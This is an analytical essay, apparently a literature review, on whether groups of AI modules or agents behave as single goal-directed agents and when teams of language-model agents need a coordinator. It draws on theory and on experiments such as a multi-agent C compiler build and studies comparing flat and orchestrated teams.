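| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David receive random offers to replace their current pizza with another, and either of them can refuse. John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. But both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so they sign a contract before the offers arrive to give up these two vetoes.

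A simple case shows the gain. Suppose they start with mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time, and get one offer, with all five toppings equally likely. The chances of ending up with each pizza are then:

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With both vetoes | 30% | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| With the contract | 20% | 20% | 40% | 20% |

The contract turns some mushroom pizzas into pepperoni and changes nothing else, which raises John's expected utility from 2.1 to 2.2 and David's from 2.5 to 2.6. If they started with anchovy three quarters of the time, David would give up too much, but they could fix this by using a random draw to bind him only one time in three.

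The pair now ranks the toppings in a single order: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. A utility function can represent that order, so the two have become one agent when choosing pizza toppings. Wentworth and Lorell argue that the same method works whenever a group prefers B to A but has no preference between some third option C and either of them. Groups without such a missing preference already maximise a utility function. They conclude that agents with vetoes have an incentive to keep making contracts until they act as a single utility maximiser.

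Wentworth and Lorell describe their argument as intuitive rather than rigorous, and they list several weaknesses. The members need similar beliefs about which offers will come, although members who disagree might bet with each other instead. Members have to plan ahead when they sign a contract, yet in the basic model they ignore the future when they trade. Negotiations can also break down. The list could include the cost of writing and enforcing contracts. Most economists deny that a single utility maximiser can represent most real markets, and Wentworth and Lorell ask why, if so, nobody has grown rich by arranging the missing contracts. High contracting costs are a plausible reason, and AI agents might well face lower ones.

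The argument depends on whether the parts can make binding agreements. Drexler pointed out that fixed functions can't negotiate or adapt to another agent's purpose, so a group of them can't make such agreements. But *Why Not Subagents?* notes that a designer or a training process could complete the modules' preferences in advance. If the hospital's developers train the scheduling and forecasting modules together to improve one overall score, each module learns to accept a worse result on its own task when that raises the overall score. Shah expects developers to train whole systems end to end, and this is therefore also a reason to expect more coherent groups.

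### Measuring goal-directedness

These arguments are about ideal agents. To find out whether a real system pursues a goal, researchers have developed a numerical version of Dennett's test, which is whether treating something as an agent helps to predict its behavior.

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) start with a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. They model how a mouse that wants the cheese would behave at every level of skill by making the probability of each action proportional to *e*^(*βU*), where *U* is the action's expected utility. When *β* is zero, the mouse moves at random, and as *β* grows, it chooses better. They find the *β* that best predicts the mouse's observed actions. The goal-directedness score is the average logarithm of the probability that this model gives to those actions, minus the same figure for random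 guessing.

For a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best model has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese and a mouse that always avoids it both score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, because the score measures how unlikely the result is to be an accident. Rescaling the utilities doesn't change the score, and a system scores zero for an outcome it can't affect.

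In another test of the measure, simulated agents crossed a small grid with a cliff. Their score fell towards zero as they acted more randomly. It also fell when the goal became easier to reach, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that an agent was trying to reach it.

The score depends heavily on which outcomes the researcher includes. Any system that acts predictably gets the maximum score for the goal of performing the actions it performs, so measuring a language model against its own text would reveal very little. If the researcher leaves out the outcome the system pursues, the score can be misleadingly low. The score can also change in a new environment, and it may be impractical to calculate for large systems.

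In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. These are different goals, but the same behaviour may fit all of them. They are right that the researcher's choices affect the measurement. But once people agree on the outcomes they care about, such as waiting times, they can check whether a proposed goal predicts what the system does.

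### Whether the measure works for groups

Composite systems add another difficulty, which Rajcic and Søgaard illustrate with two mice that react to each other. To predict one mouse, a researcher has to know how it expects the other to behave, which depends on what the other expects. Methods from game theory can handle this, but the work grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. MacDermott and colleagues' formula allows several decisions at once, so a researcher could treat the outputs of all the hospital's modules as one agent's decisions, but the formula doesn't show when that simplification is justified.

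To decide whether a group counts as one agent, Jørgensen and colleagues describe the system twice, once with all its separate agents and once with the group as a single agent. They count the group as one agent if the simpler description gives the same predictions as the detailed one, even after someone intervenes to change the agents' preferences or circumstances.

They tried this on a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, in which each country chooses how much to pollute. They changed how much the citizens valued pollution, then tested whether a model that treated each country as one agent could predict the new pollution levels. The baseline predicted that the levels would stay the same.

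| How citizens decide | Error compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| They report their preferences, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility | 95.0% lower |
| The country adopts the median vote | 88.6% lower |
| One randomly chosen citizen decides | 9.3% higher |

The citizens are the same in each case, so the difference comes from the rule that combines their preferences. The first result is almost guaranteed, because adding up the citizens' utilities gives the country exactly the kind of utility function the model assumes. The last result is partly due to chance, since no model could predict which citizen would decide. The median vote is the most informative case, because the country behaved much as if it were maximising a utility function, though nothing in the rule makes it do so. This is a simple simulation with convenient formulas, and the researchers have not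 yet applied the method to teams of language models.

Small examples show that the goals of the parts are a poor guide to the goal of the whole. Suppose two modules share one goal, and each can use an old timetable or a new one. They score 2 if both use the new one, 1 if both use the old one and 0 if they differ. If both are using the old timetable, neither can improve the score by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent controlling both would switch them together. Copies of one model with identical goals therefore don't automatically form one agent, though they can if each expects the other to follow its lead.

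Modules can also act together like one agent with a goal that none of them has individually. In a common design for learning systems, an "actor" picks the actions that a "critic" predicts will earn the most reward, and the critic's only goal is to predict accurately. Neither aims at the reward itself, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a simple one-step case, the pair behaves exactly like one agent that maximises it.

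Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't apply to this pair. Suppose one outcome has a reward of 5 and a prediction of 1, while in another both are 3. The actor prefers the second because the prediction is higher, and the critic prefers it because the prediction is correct. The pair as a whole prefers the first because the reward is higher. A group that overrides the unanimous preferences of its parts can therefore have a goal that none of them has.

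Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that, under certain technical conditions, a group isn't an agent in any meaningful sense if none of its parts would change their way of acting in response to changes in the other parts or the environment. This supports Drexler's confidence in fixed functions. It is less reassuring about language-model agents, which can read about a change and adjust to it.

### What follows for modular design

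Designers influence the answer more than either side's general claims suggest. They choose the arbitration rule, whether modules can make lasting agreements, and whether to train them towards a shared score. A hospital that wants its manager to see the conflict between keeping operating theatres full and keeping beds free should train the modules for those two goals separately and send their disagreements to the manager. Training both modules to reduce total waiting time would probably shorten waits more, but the manager would no longer see the conflict.

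An incoherent system can still do harm, for example by going in circles and wasting a hospital's budget, and anyone who profits from fixing the problem has a reason to make the system more coherent. A coherent system is not necessarily dangerous. If it respects its modules' unanimous preferences, Harsanyi's theorem implies that its goals concern only things that at least one module's goals concern. If every module's goals concern only this week's timetable, so do the system's, although it might still pursue a good timetable by harmful means.

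None of the theorems shows how often real groups of modules will act as one agent. Soares's separate argument that long tasks require something like wanting would be a reason to expect this. Developers can look for evidence by testing the whole system under changed conditions. For example, they could stop counting the removal of duplicate entries as progress on the waiting list. If the modules together switched to another way of shortening the list, without anyone changing their individual tasks, the goal "shorten the list" would predict the system's behavior better than any description of its parts.

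## What experiments show about the need for a coordinator

The modules of a hospital system might cut waiting times without forming a single agent, as long as they divide the work sensibly and their results fit together. Many designs rely on a coordinator to ensure this. Ngo warned that such a coordinator would be hard to keep safe, but his warning matters much less if competent agents can manage without one. Since late 2025, researchers have tested whether they can, using teams of language-model agents on tasks ranging from financial analysis to writing a compiler.

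### Five arrangements with the same budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five arrangements:

- a single agent;
- independent agents, which work separately while a program joins their answers without comparing them;
- a centralised team, in which an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results;
- a decentralised team, in which agents of equal standing debate until they agree;
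- a hybrid team, which has an orchestrator but also lets the agents message each other.

The study tested 260 configurations, using up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. Every arrangement had the same instructions, tools and total computing budget, so the members of a team had to share the computing that a single agent could use alone. For five of the six sets, the table shows the single agent's average success rate and the relative change for three kinds of team.

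| Task | Single agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +74.5% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −5.4% | −3.1% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −41.5% | −50.3% |

The financial tasks are easy to split because one agent can read a company's official filings while another follows regulatory news and a third looks at the company's operations. The success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1% with an orchestrator to combine the findings.

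Crafting can't be usefully divided among agents. To make a stone wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone to the crafting grid and crafts the wall. In a centralised team, one agent researched the recipe and another checked an inventory that everyone could already see, so the team spent much of its budget on messages about a three-step task.

The sixth set consisted of command-line tasks. Independent agents did 1.7% better than a single agent and centralised teams did 19.2% worse, but each configuration ran on only 20 tasks, so these figures are very uncertain.

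Success depended more on whether agents communicated than on whether they had an orchestrator. Decentralised teams did better than centralised ones on three of the five tasks in the table and worse on two. Kim and colleagues give average success rates of 47.7% for decentralised teams, 46.3% for centralised ones and 46.6% for a single agent, but 37.0% for independent agents. Communication helped partly because agents caught each other's mistakes. Independent agents lost track of facts they had already established at a rate of 24.1%, compared with 11.2% in decentralised teams and 8.3% in centralised ones, so most of this reduction was achieved without an orchestrator. The independent agents were also at a disadvantage because the program that combined their answers didn't take a vote.

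Teams tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks. This result held up best in the study's statistical checks. It suggests that teams will be less useful for any given task as models improve, although people will presumably give the models harder tasks.

### What the error factors measure

Kim and colleagues also report that errors multiply by 17.2 with independent agents and by 4.4 with an orchestrator. The first figure can't mean that independent agents failed 17 times as often as a single agent, because the single agent already failed on more than half of the tasks.

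The study has two measures of error amplification. The task-level factor divides a team's failure rate by the single agent's:

*A*(task) = (1 − *P*(team)) / (1 − *P*(single))

Here *P* is the share of tasks completed. With the averages above, independent agents get 0.630/0.534, or about 1.18, and centralised teams get 1.01. The study gives a typical range of 1.1 to 1.3.

The much larger numbers are trace-level factors, which estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the number of tokens (the units of text that models process) in the record of each run. The factor is 5.1 for hybrid teams and 7.8 for decentralised ones. It is hard to interpret for independent agents, because they never communicate and, by the study's own count of error types, have no coordination failures.

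The trace-level factor also had no statistically significant effect of its own on success once the analysis included measures such as efficiency. Decentralised teams have a higher factor than centralised ones but succeed slightly more often. The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are therefore weak evidence that a team needs an orchestrator.

### Dividing up a large software project

Most teams in that study had three or four agents, and none had more than nine. The number of turns grew faster than the number of agents, and the fitted curve predicts about 157 turns for a team of ten, compared with 7 for a single agent. Hundreds of agents could not work together if they all had to communicate that much.

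*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, by Wilson Lin, describes how Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, tried to run hundreds of agents on one project. Its first design, in the months before January 2026, gave all agents equal status. Each agent checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock prevented two agents from claiming the same task. Agents held locks for too long or failed to release them, and twenty agents slowed to the speed of two or three. Some crashed while holding a lock, and others changed the file without one.

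Cursor then dropped the locks. Any agent could read the file, but an agent's edit failed if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This was more reliable, but the agents made small, safe changes, and none of them took responsibility for the hard parts of the project.

The next design separated the roles:

- Planners explore the code and create tasks. They can start sub-planners for particular areas.
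- Workers each take one task and finish it, without coordinating with other workers.
- A judge decides at the end of each cycle whether to continue, and the next cycle starts afresh.

According to Lin, this solved most of the coordination problems. The agents worked on a web browser for nearly a week and wrote over a million lines of code. Cursor had also tried an "integrator" to control quality and resolve conflicts between changes, but removed it because it caused more delays than it prevented, and the workers could already resolve conflicts themselves.

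Cursor's experience is good evidence that equal agents can get stuck when no agent assigns the hard tasks. But it is one company's account, without side-by-side measurements of the two designs. Lin also says that much of the system's behaviour depended on how the agents' instructions were worded. He reports how much code the browser contains but doesn't say how many web pages it displays correctly. The final design also has no single agent in charge, since many planners share the planning and a separate judge decides when to stop.

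### A compiler without an orchestrator

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026 by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, reported a large project that also had no planners. Carlini set 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build a working Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three types of processor.

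The agents had no way to message each other. They coordinated through a shared repository, which stored the code and its history:

1. An agent claims a task by adding a small text file, named after the task, to a shared folder. If two agents claim the same task, the version-control software accepts the first claim and the second agent has to choose something else.
2. The agent works on its own copy of the code. It then merges in the other agents' changes, uploads the result and deletes its claim.
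3. A new session starts with no memory of the previous one. It reads the notes that earlier sessions left and usually picks the "next most obvious" problem.

Tests made this possible. Carlini collected high-quality test suites for compilers, so at first the agents had hundreds of separate failures to choose from, and each could fix a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent worked on compiling a different small open-source program.

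The work stalled when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which was one giant task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents were no better than one. Carlini got them moving again with a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault lay somewhere in that selection, and further rounds could narrow it down. The agents could now look for different bugs in different files.

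Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini also added automatic checks that stopped agents from submitting such changes. He gave some agents special roles, such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation. He says he put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. No agent was in charge during the work, but a person chose the goal, prepared the checks and found a new way to divide the work when the old one failed.

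The agents also reached a limit that better coordination might not have removed. Their compiler produced less efficient code than GCC does with all optimisations switched off, and Carlini tried hard to fix several such faults but did not fully succeed.

Cursor's locks failed with 20 agents, but Carlini's worked with 16. Carlini's agents had a separate file for each claim, while Cursor's had to take turns with one file. Carlini's tests also gave his agents a clear next task at all times. The two projects used different models too, so it isn't certain which difference mattered most. Locks alone are not enough. *Before the Pull Request* (2026), which presents a tool for coordinating coding agents without a central server, reports that agents that only claim tasks still rediscover what others have found, and that adding a shared record of the work prevents this.

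### Searching for flaws and building a game

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a larger group with even less direction. In August 2026 the company reported giving 45 agents the same instruction, to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic also ran independent agents that each searched an assigned part of the code. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the results were:

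| | Agents with a forum | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| Where they searched | Anywhere in the projects | Assigned core directories |

The forum group found almost 13 times as many flaws as the independent agents, but it used about four times as many tokens. Roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the core directories, in places the independent agents weren't searching. Excluding those, the group found about 5 flaws per million tokens, and Anthropic describes the two methods as comparable.

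The forum may still have helped. Its members built tools for themselves and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results. But the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of coordinating from that of choosing where to search. A fairer test would let independent agents search anywhere with the same number of tokens. The result does show that 45 agents can keep making discoveries for a long time when nobody assigns them tasks.

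Anthropic then gave groups of 10 to 80 agents a job whose parts depend on each other much more. Each group had 12 hours to build a fantasy game playable in a web browser. Anthropic told some groups to form their own teams and gave others a list of teams to form, such as programming, artistic direction and play-testing. In a third version, one agent was the chief executive and the rest had to take assignments from it.

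The choice of instructions made little difference, and all the games were bad. They ran at speeds unsuited to people and had baffling interfaces. The experiment shows that appointing a chief executive isn't enough to make an incapable group produce a good game. Because every version failed, it can't show whether a chief executive would help a group already capable of making one.

The choice of model made a bigger difference to how the agents worked together. In groups of 80, agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes to the code and those using Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but most never became part of the game, often because they conflicted. Agents using Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by mostly staying in their own files. Only agents using Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and got most of their changes accepted.

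### Seeing the other agent's work

*CooperBench* (2026) tests pairs of coding agents that add different features to the same program. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as a single agent assigned both features.

In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested several ways to close this gap. In each task, two people make separate requests about the same code. Some requests are complementary, so one agent's code must work with the other's. Others are contradictory, meaning that both require changes to the same lines. For example, one person might want a list sorted without regard to capital letters, and another might want it in descending order. One line of code can do both, but two agents working separately will probably write incompatible versions of it.

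With Claude Opus 4.8, the share of tasks in which the final code satisfied both requests was:

| Arrangement | Contradictory requests | Complementary requests |
|---|---|---|
| One agent handles both | 62% | 86% |
| An orchestrator delegates each request | 58% | 77% |
| One agent finishes before the other starts | 54% | 77% |
| Both work at once and can send messages | 20% | 63% |
| Both work at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |

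An orchestrator helped a great deal compared with agents working at the same time, but a simple hand-off helped almost as much. Across six other combinations of model and coding tool, the hand-off did better than the orchestrator, averaging 60% on contradictory requests compared with the orchestrator's 46%. The second agent didn't need direction because it could see the first agent's finished code.

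Messages between agents were a poor substitute for a coordinator. Agents usually discussed the right topics, but they often read messages too late or didn't do what they had agreed to do. In some cases, each agent left the other to merge the code.

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, found a similar pattern with 16 agents working on complex planning problems, such as moving an organisation to a new security system. In one arrangement, a coordinator assigned roles and the other agents worked in parallel. In another, the agents worked in a fixed order, and each saw the earlier agents' output before choosing its own role or contributing nothing. Another model graded the results. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the fixed-order arrangement scored 0.875 out of 1 and the one with a coordinator scored 0.767.

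In one version of an earlier test, which used eight agents and a weaker model, all the agents chose their roles at once, knowing only which roles the others had taken on previous tasks. This version scored 0.503, compared with 0.724 for the fixed order, partly because agents duplicated each other's roles.

Dochkina presents this as a case for letting agents organise themselves, but the arrangements also differed in what agents could see, and the coordinator's agents had to work without each other's results. A coordinator that passed finished work from one agent to the next might have done equally well. Less capable models also gained less from organising themselves. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did 3.5% better when agents could choose their own roles than when roles were fixed, while GLM-5 did 9.6% worse.

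Working in order makes agents wait their turn, which is practical for two agents but not for the hundreds that Cursor ran.

### Recognising correct reasoning

Agents can also learn how to divide the work. Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, put three models in a team: o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. They chose older models so that the problems would leave room for improvement. The team learned from 15 mathematics problems:

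1. The models start with a simple routine, in which they solve a problem separately, debate it for two rounds and vote.
2. One member, o3-mini, reads the records of these discussions and proposes changes, such as new roles, a different order of speaking or an extra round of checking.
3. The team tries each change. If it solves the original problem, the team tests it on five others.
4. The researchers keep the ten strategies that work best as a set and make no further changes to them.
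5. On a new problem, the team runs all ten strategies, and o3-mini chooses the answer with the best written support.

DeepSeek-V3 finds cases that the other two models miss but also makes more errors, so in one strategy only the other two check its disputed steps.

Over five sets of mathematics and physics problems, the team averaged 66.7%, compared with 48.8% for its strongest member. Much of that gap reflects extra computation, since one model playing all the roles with about the same computing budget reached 58.7%. The team's remaining 8-point advantage didn't come just from picking the best of three answers. Choosing a correct answer whenever any member had found one alone would have scored 59.0%. On one competition problem, for example, all three members were wrong at first. One had the right method but miscounted, another corrected the count, and the third checked the result.

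A second team, made of three other models, gained much less on questions about science, general knowledge and logic. It scored 72.8%, compared with 72.1% for one model playing all the roles. At least one of the team's strategies produced a correct answer for 87.9% of the questions, so the team often had the right answer but chose a wrong one.

Pappu and colleagues therefore measured how easy it is to recognise correct reasoning in each subject. They showed ten other models pairs of solutions, one right and one wrong, and counted how often the models picked the right one. They ranked eight sets of problems by this score and again by how much the team improved on its strongest member. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 means an identical order.

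This is a correlation across only eight sets, and the method makes some correlation likely, because the team's last step is to choose between right and wrong solutions. But the explanation is plausible, since one member's good idea can't help the others unless they can tell that it is good.

Although the team is called "self-organizing," one member partly leads it by designing the strategies and choosing the final answers. Between those two steps, no model directs the others, and the models follow a fixed script that they helped write.

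### Dependence and checkable progress

Two factors explain these results better than the presence of a coordinator: how much the parts of a job depend on each other, and whether the agents can check their progress automatically. Carlini's kernel is the clearest case. The agents and the goal stayed the same and there was never a coordinator, but progress stopped when the work became one large task and resumed when a new test divided it again.

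Dependence limits speed first. Amdahl's law applies to teams too. If a fraction *p* of a job can run in parallel, *n* agents can make it faster by at most a factor of

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

When 95% of a job can run in parallel, 16 agents can work up to 9.1 times as fast as one, but when only 50% can, the limit is 1.9 times. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) tested this on tasks whose steps depended on each other to different degrees and found that real teams of language models stayed within the limit. Extra agents barely helped on tasks whose steps had to happen in order.

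Agents that depend on each other's work also need to communicate. If each of *n* agents has to consult every other, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links between them, which is 120 for 16 agents. A coordinator or a shared repository reduces this to one link per agent. Carlini's agents used a shared repository, which let them work without a coordinator or messages.

Neither solution helps much when every step depends on the one before. Centralised teams did half as well as a single agent at crafting. In Mediratta and colleagues' study, a single agent given both requests did best. These results fit Bryson's argument that parts which must coordinate constantly belong in one agent. For such work, the alternative to a flat team is usually a single agent, not a coordinator.

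Automatic checks can do two of the four jobs in the hospital example, because a failing test gives an agent its next task and a passing test shows that the task is done. The game-building agents had no such test for whether a game was fun, and a chief executive agent had no better way to judge that than the others did.

However, the checks have to cover the combined result. When Mediratta and colleagues let agents run the tests for their requests, a single agent given both contradictory requests succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 38% for two agents working separately, each with the tests for its own request. The hospital's scheduling and forecasting modules could likewise each pass their own test with plans that can't both be carried out.

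The case for a coordinator is therefore strongest when a large project can be divided, but how to divide it isn't obvious at the start. Cursor's browser was such a project, and planners helped. Even then, the coordinator may not need to be an agent. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) treats coordination as a scheduling problem, in which a small program with fixed rules gives each agent a separate area of the code and sets the order for merging their work. This can work only if someone correctly predicts which files each task will affect and the agents stay within their areas. On an unfamiliar project, that prediction may be the hardest part of the planning.

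### Coordination as the missing part of general AI

Edward Chang, a computer scientist at Stanford, makes a much broader claim for coordination. Chang (2025), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, responds to critics who call language models a dead end because they only match patterns. He agrees that the models are stores of patterns, but thinks general intelligence needs such a store. In his view, the main thing missing is a layer above it with four functions:

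- bringing out the patterns that suit the task, for example by giving the model a few well-chosen examples;
- checking whether the reasoning supports the answer;
- remembering earlier decisions and the reasons for them, so that the system can go back on them;
- managing disagreement between agents, and deciding when to answer, revise or refuse.

None of these functions requires an agent in charge. Carlini's project had versions of most of them in its tests, stored notes and rules for claiming tasks.

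Chang's main experiment concerns the second function. On 100 mathematics problems with misleading hints, GPT-3.5 never followed the wrong hint, GPT-4o did so 4.2% of the time and GPT-5.1 11.4% of the time. In some cases GPT-5.1's reasoning reached the right answer, but its final output followed the hint anyway. Chang then added a judge, without access to the right answers, that compared the reasoning with the final output and triggered another attempt when they disagreed. With the judge added, the model no longer followed any wrong hints.

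With the judge, it still accepted 88% of the correct hints. Chang does not report how many it accepted without the judge, so it is unclear whether the extra checking made it reject more correct hints.

This is good evidence that a separate check can correct a particular fault, but it falls well short of showing that coordination is the main thing AI lacks. Most of the evidence comes from Chang's own related work, and the experiment adds a checker to one model without testing how a group divides a large job. The orchestrators in Kim and colleagues' study also checked their agents' work, yet centralised teams did no better on average than a single agent. Chang accepts that a coordination layer can't supply knowledge the model never learned, and that debate between agents is too slow for some tasks.

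His definition of the layer is also very broad. If any test, memory or stopping rule counts, almost every useful AI system already has such a layer, which makes the claim that AI needs one hard to dispute.

Chang makes one testable prediction. Models up to GPT-5.2 scored at least 96% on a safety measure for questions about what the evidence shows, but only 20% to 75% on questions about what would have happened if something had been different. He predicts that larger models and more training in reasoning will never bring the second score within ten points of the first unless developers add an external layer. A single model that learned to check its own reasoning well enough to close that gap would refute him.

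## Whether one general model does better than a set of specialists

Chang's prediction is part of a wider dispute about whether one general model can match a system of specialised parts, and with what trade-offs. The answer has changed as models have improved, partly because a specialist no longer has to be a separate model.

### Why build specialists

Engineers build large programs from separate parts so that they can write, test and replace each part without touching the others. The hospital could install a better forecasting module and leave the drafting module as it is. Specialised parts can also be much better at their tasks than a general model. In 2023, chatbots often proposed illegal chess moves, while free chess programs could beat any human. A chess program can't output an illegal move because its developers built in the rules, and they tuned the rest of it to win games. A chatbot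 could play well by passing each position to a chess program.

*Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do* (2024) applies this argument to AI agents that operate a computer through its screen. It pairs a general model that decides what to do with a separate module that finds the right place on the screen. Developers can then adapt the module to new software without retraining the general model. The paper assumes, but does not test, that no single model of any size is likely to cope with every environment.

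### A module for each need

Some of the clearest evidence for modules comes from small agents that learn by trial and error which actions earn reward. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) gave such agents four needs, like an animal's needs for food and water. The fuller, published version is *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023).

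The agent moved around a grid in which four resources were concentrated in different places. Moving through a resource raised the matching internal level, and all the levels fell slowly over time. All four levels started at 0.5, and the aim was to keep each one at 5 during a single life of 30,000 steps.

The monolithic agent had one network, trained on a single reward that combined the four needs. The modular agent had four smaller networks, with about the same number of parameters in total, each trained on the reward for one need. A module's reward for a step was the fall in the squared distance between its need's level and 5. Raising a level from 1 to 2 earned 16 − 9 = 7, while raising it from 3 to 4 earned 4 − 1 = 3, so neglected needs had more influence.

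Each module estimates how much reward its own need will get, now and later, if the agent takes a given action. The modular agent adds up these estimates and takes the action with the largest total:

*a*\* = arg maxₐ Σᵢ *Q*ᵢ(*a*)

Here *Q*ᵢ(*a*) is module *i*'s estimate for action *a*. Suppose an agent with two needs has food to the north, water to the south and some of both to the east:

| | North | East | South | West |
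|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food module | 6 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Water module | 0 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 8 | 5 | 2 |

The only central component adds the two modules' estimates. The agent goes east, although neither module ranks east first. If it has just eaten and the food module's estimates drop to a fifth of these values, the totals become 1.2, 4.8, 5 and 1.2, and the agent goes south to drink.

Learning agents usually start by acting at random to discover what the world contains. The monolithic agent did better the longer this phase lasted, up to 10,000 steps. With a phase of just one step, the modular agent did at least as well as the best monolithic ones. Dulberg and colleagues explain that the modules explore for each other. When the agent goes to drink, the food module learns about places it would never have chosen. The modular agent also reached stable levels sooner, and in the 2023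 version it coped well as the number of needs grew.

Halfway through some runs, the researchers fixed one level at 20, far above anything the agent had met. The monolithic agent lost control of the other three levels and didn't clearly recover, while the modular agent kept them steady. The reward formula may explain part of this difference. The combined reward was the fall in √Σ(5 − *h*ᵢ)⁴, where *h*ᵢ is the level of need *i*. With one level stuck at 20, raising another from 3 to 4 while the rest are near 5 earns about 0.03, compared with 3 before the level was fixed. A module with its own reward still earns 3. This is good evidence against combining needs this way, but weaker evidence against single networks, because a plain sum of squared distances wouldn't have this fault.

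### When modules ignore each other

The summed-value rule can also fail if each module learns as though it will choose every later action itself, which is how Dulberg's modules learned. Researchers knew about this flaw long before Dulberg's study. Russell and Zimdars's *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* showed in 2003 that the rule leads to the best overall behaviour if each module instead learns the value of what the whole agent does.

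*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple example of an agent that adds up the values from two modules, one for each goal. The agent can wait or go to either goal, which is worth 1 and ends the run. If a reward one step later counts for 0.9 of its value, each module values waiting at 0.9, because its calculation assumes that the agent will go to that module's goal next. Waiting scores 1.8 in total and each goal scores 1, so the agent waits forever.

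Waiting wins in this example only if a delayed reward keeps more than half its value per step. Dulberg and colleagues set the figure at exactly half, which suited the monolithic agent best, so their experiment may have largely avoided the problem. This setting also made both agents very short-sighted, since a reward five steps away counted for about 3% of its full value. Laroche and colleagues propose that each module should instead predict what the whole system will do next.

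Later work also found that adding up the modules' values can't guarantee that an urgent need comes first, because a minor one with large enough values can outweigh it. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) therefore changes the modules' values so that the sum follows a fixed order of priority. Modules still help with learning speed. In *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*, a single-network agent needed much longer training than a modular one to learn how to weigh its sources of information. The modular agent learned faster because its designers had built in how the parts of the task fit together. Shah would expect that advantage to shrink with more data and computing power.

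### What gets lost between the parts

A general model avoids the duplicated learning that Ngo objected to. It also avoids losing information when one part passes its results to another.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, turn the second point into a proof. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single agent can read, and *M* the messages that a team produces from *C*. Then

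*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A single agent that has *C* could write the same messages and then answer just as the team does, so its lowest possible error rate can't be higher than the team's.

The proof assumes that the single agent makes full use of everything it reads. Real models overlook details in long or cluttered text, so a team that filters the text first may do better. The proof also measures information without accounting for the work needed to use it. For example, a chess position contains all the information needed to find the best move, so a chess program's advice adds no information, but it still helps a model that can't find the move itself.

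Tran and Kiela also compared a single agent with five kinds of team on questions that require linking several facts, giving each the same budget of reasoning tokens. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% and the best kind of team, a pair of debaters, averaged 38.0%. With only 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning, the debaters led 37.0% to 29.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better in some teams than alone even with 500 tokens, but Tran and Kiela warn that its budget setting is unreliable and can make teams look better than they are.

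The loss can be much larger when no agent starts with all the facts. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a test in which groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. Facts known to all four agents favoured the wrong option, but facts known to only one agent should have been enough to show that the other was right. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Groups using Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups using other models 17% to 36% of the time, over 400 trials per model. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

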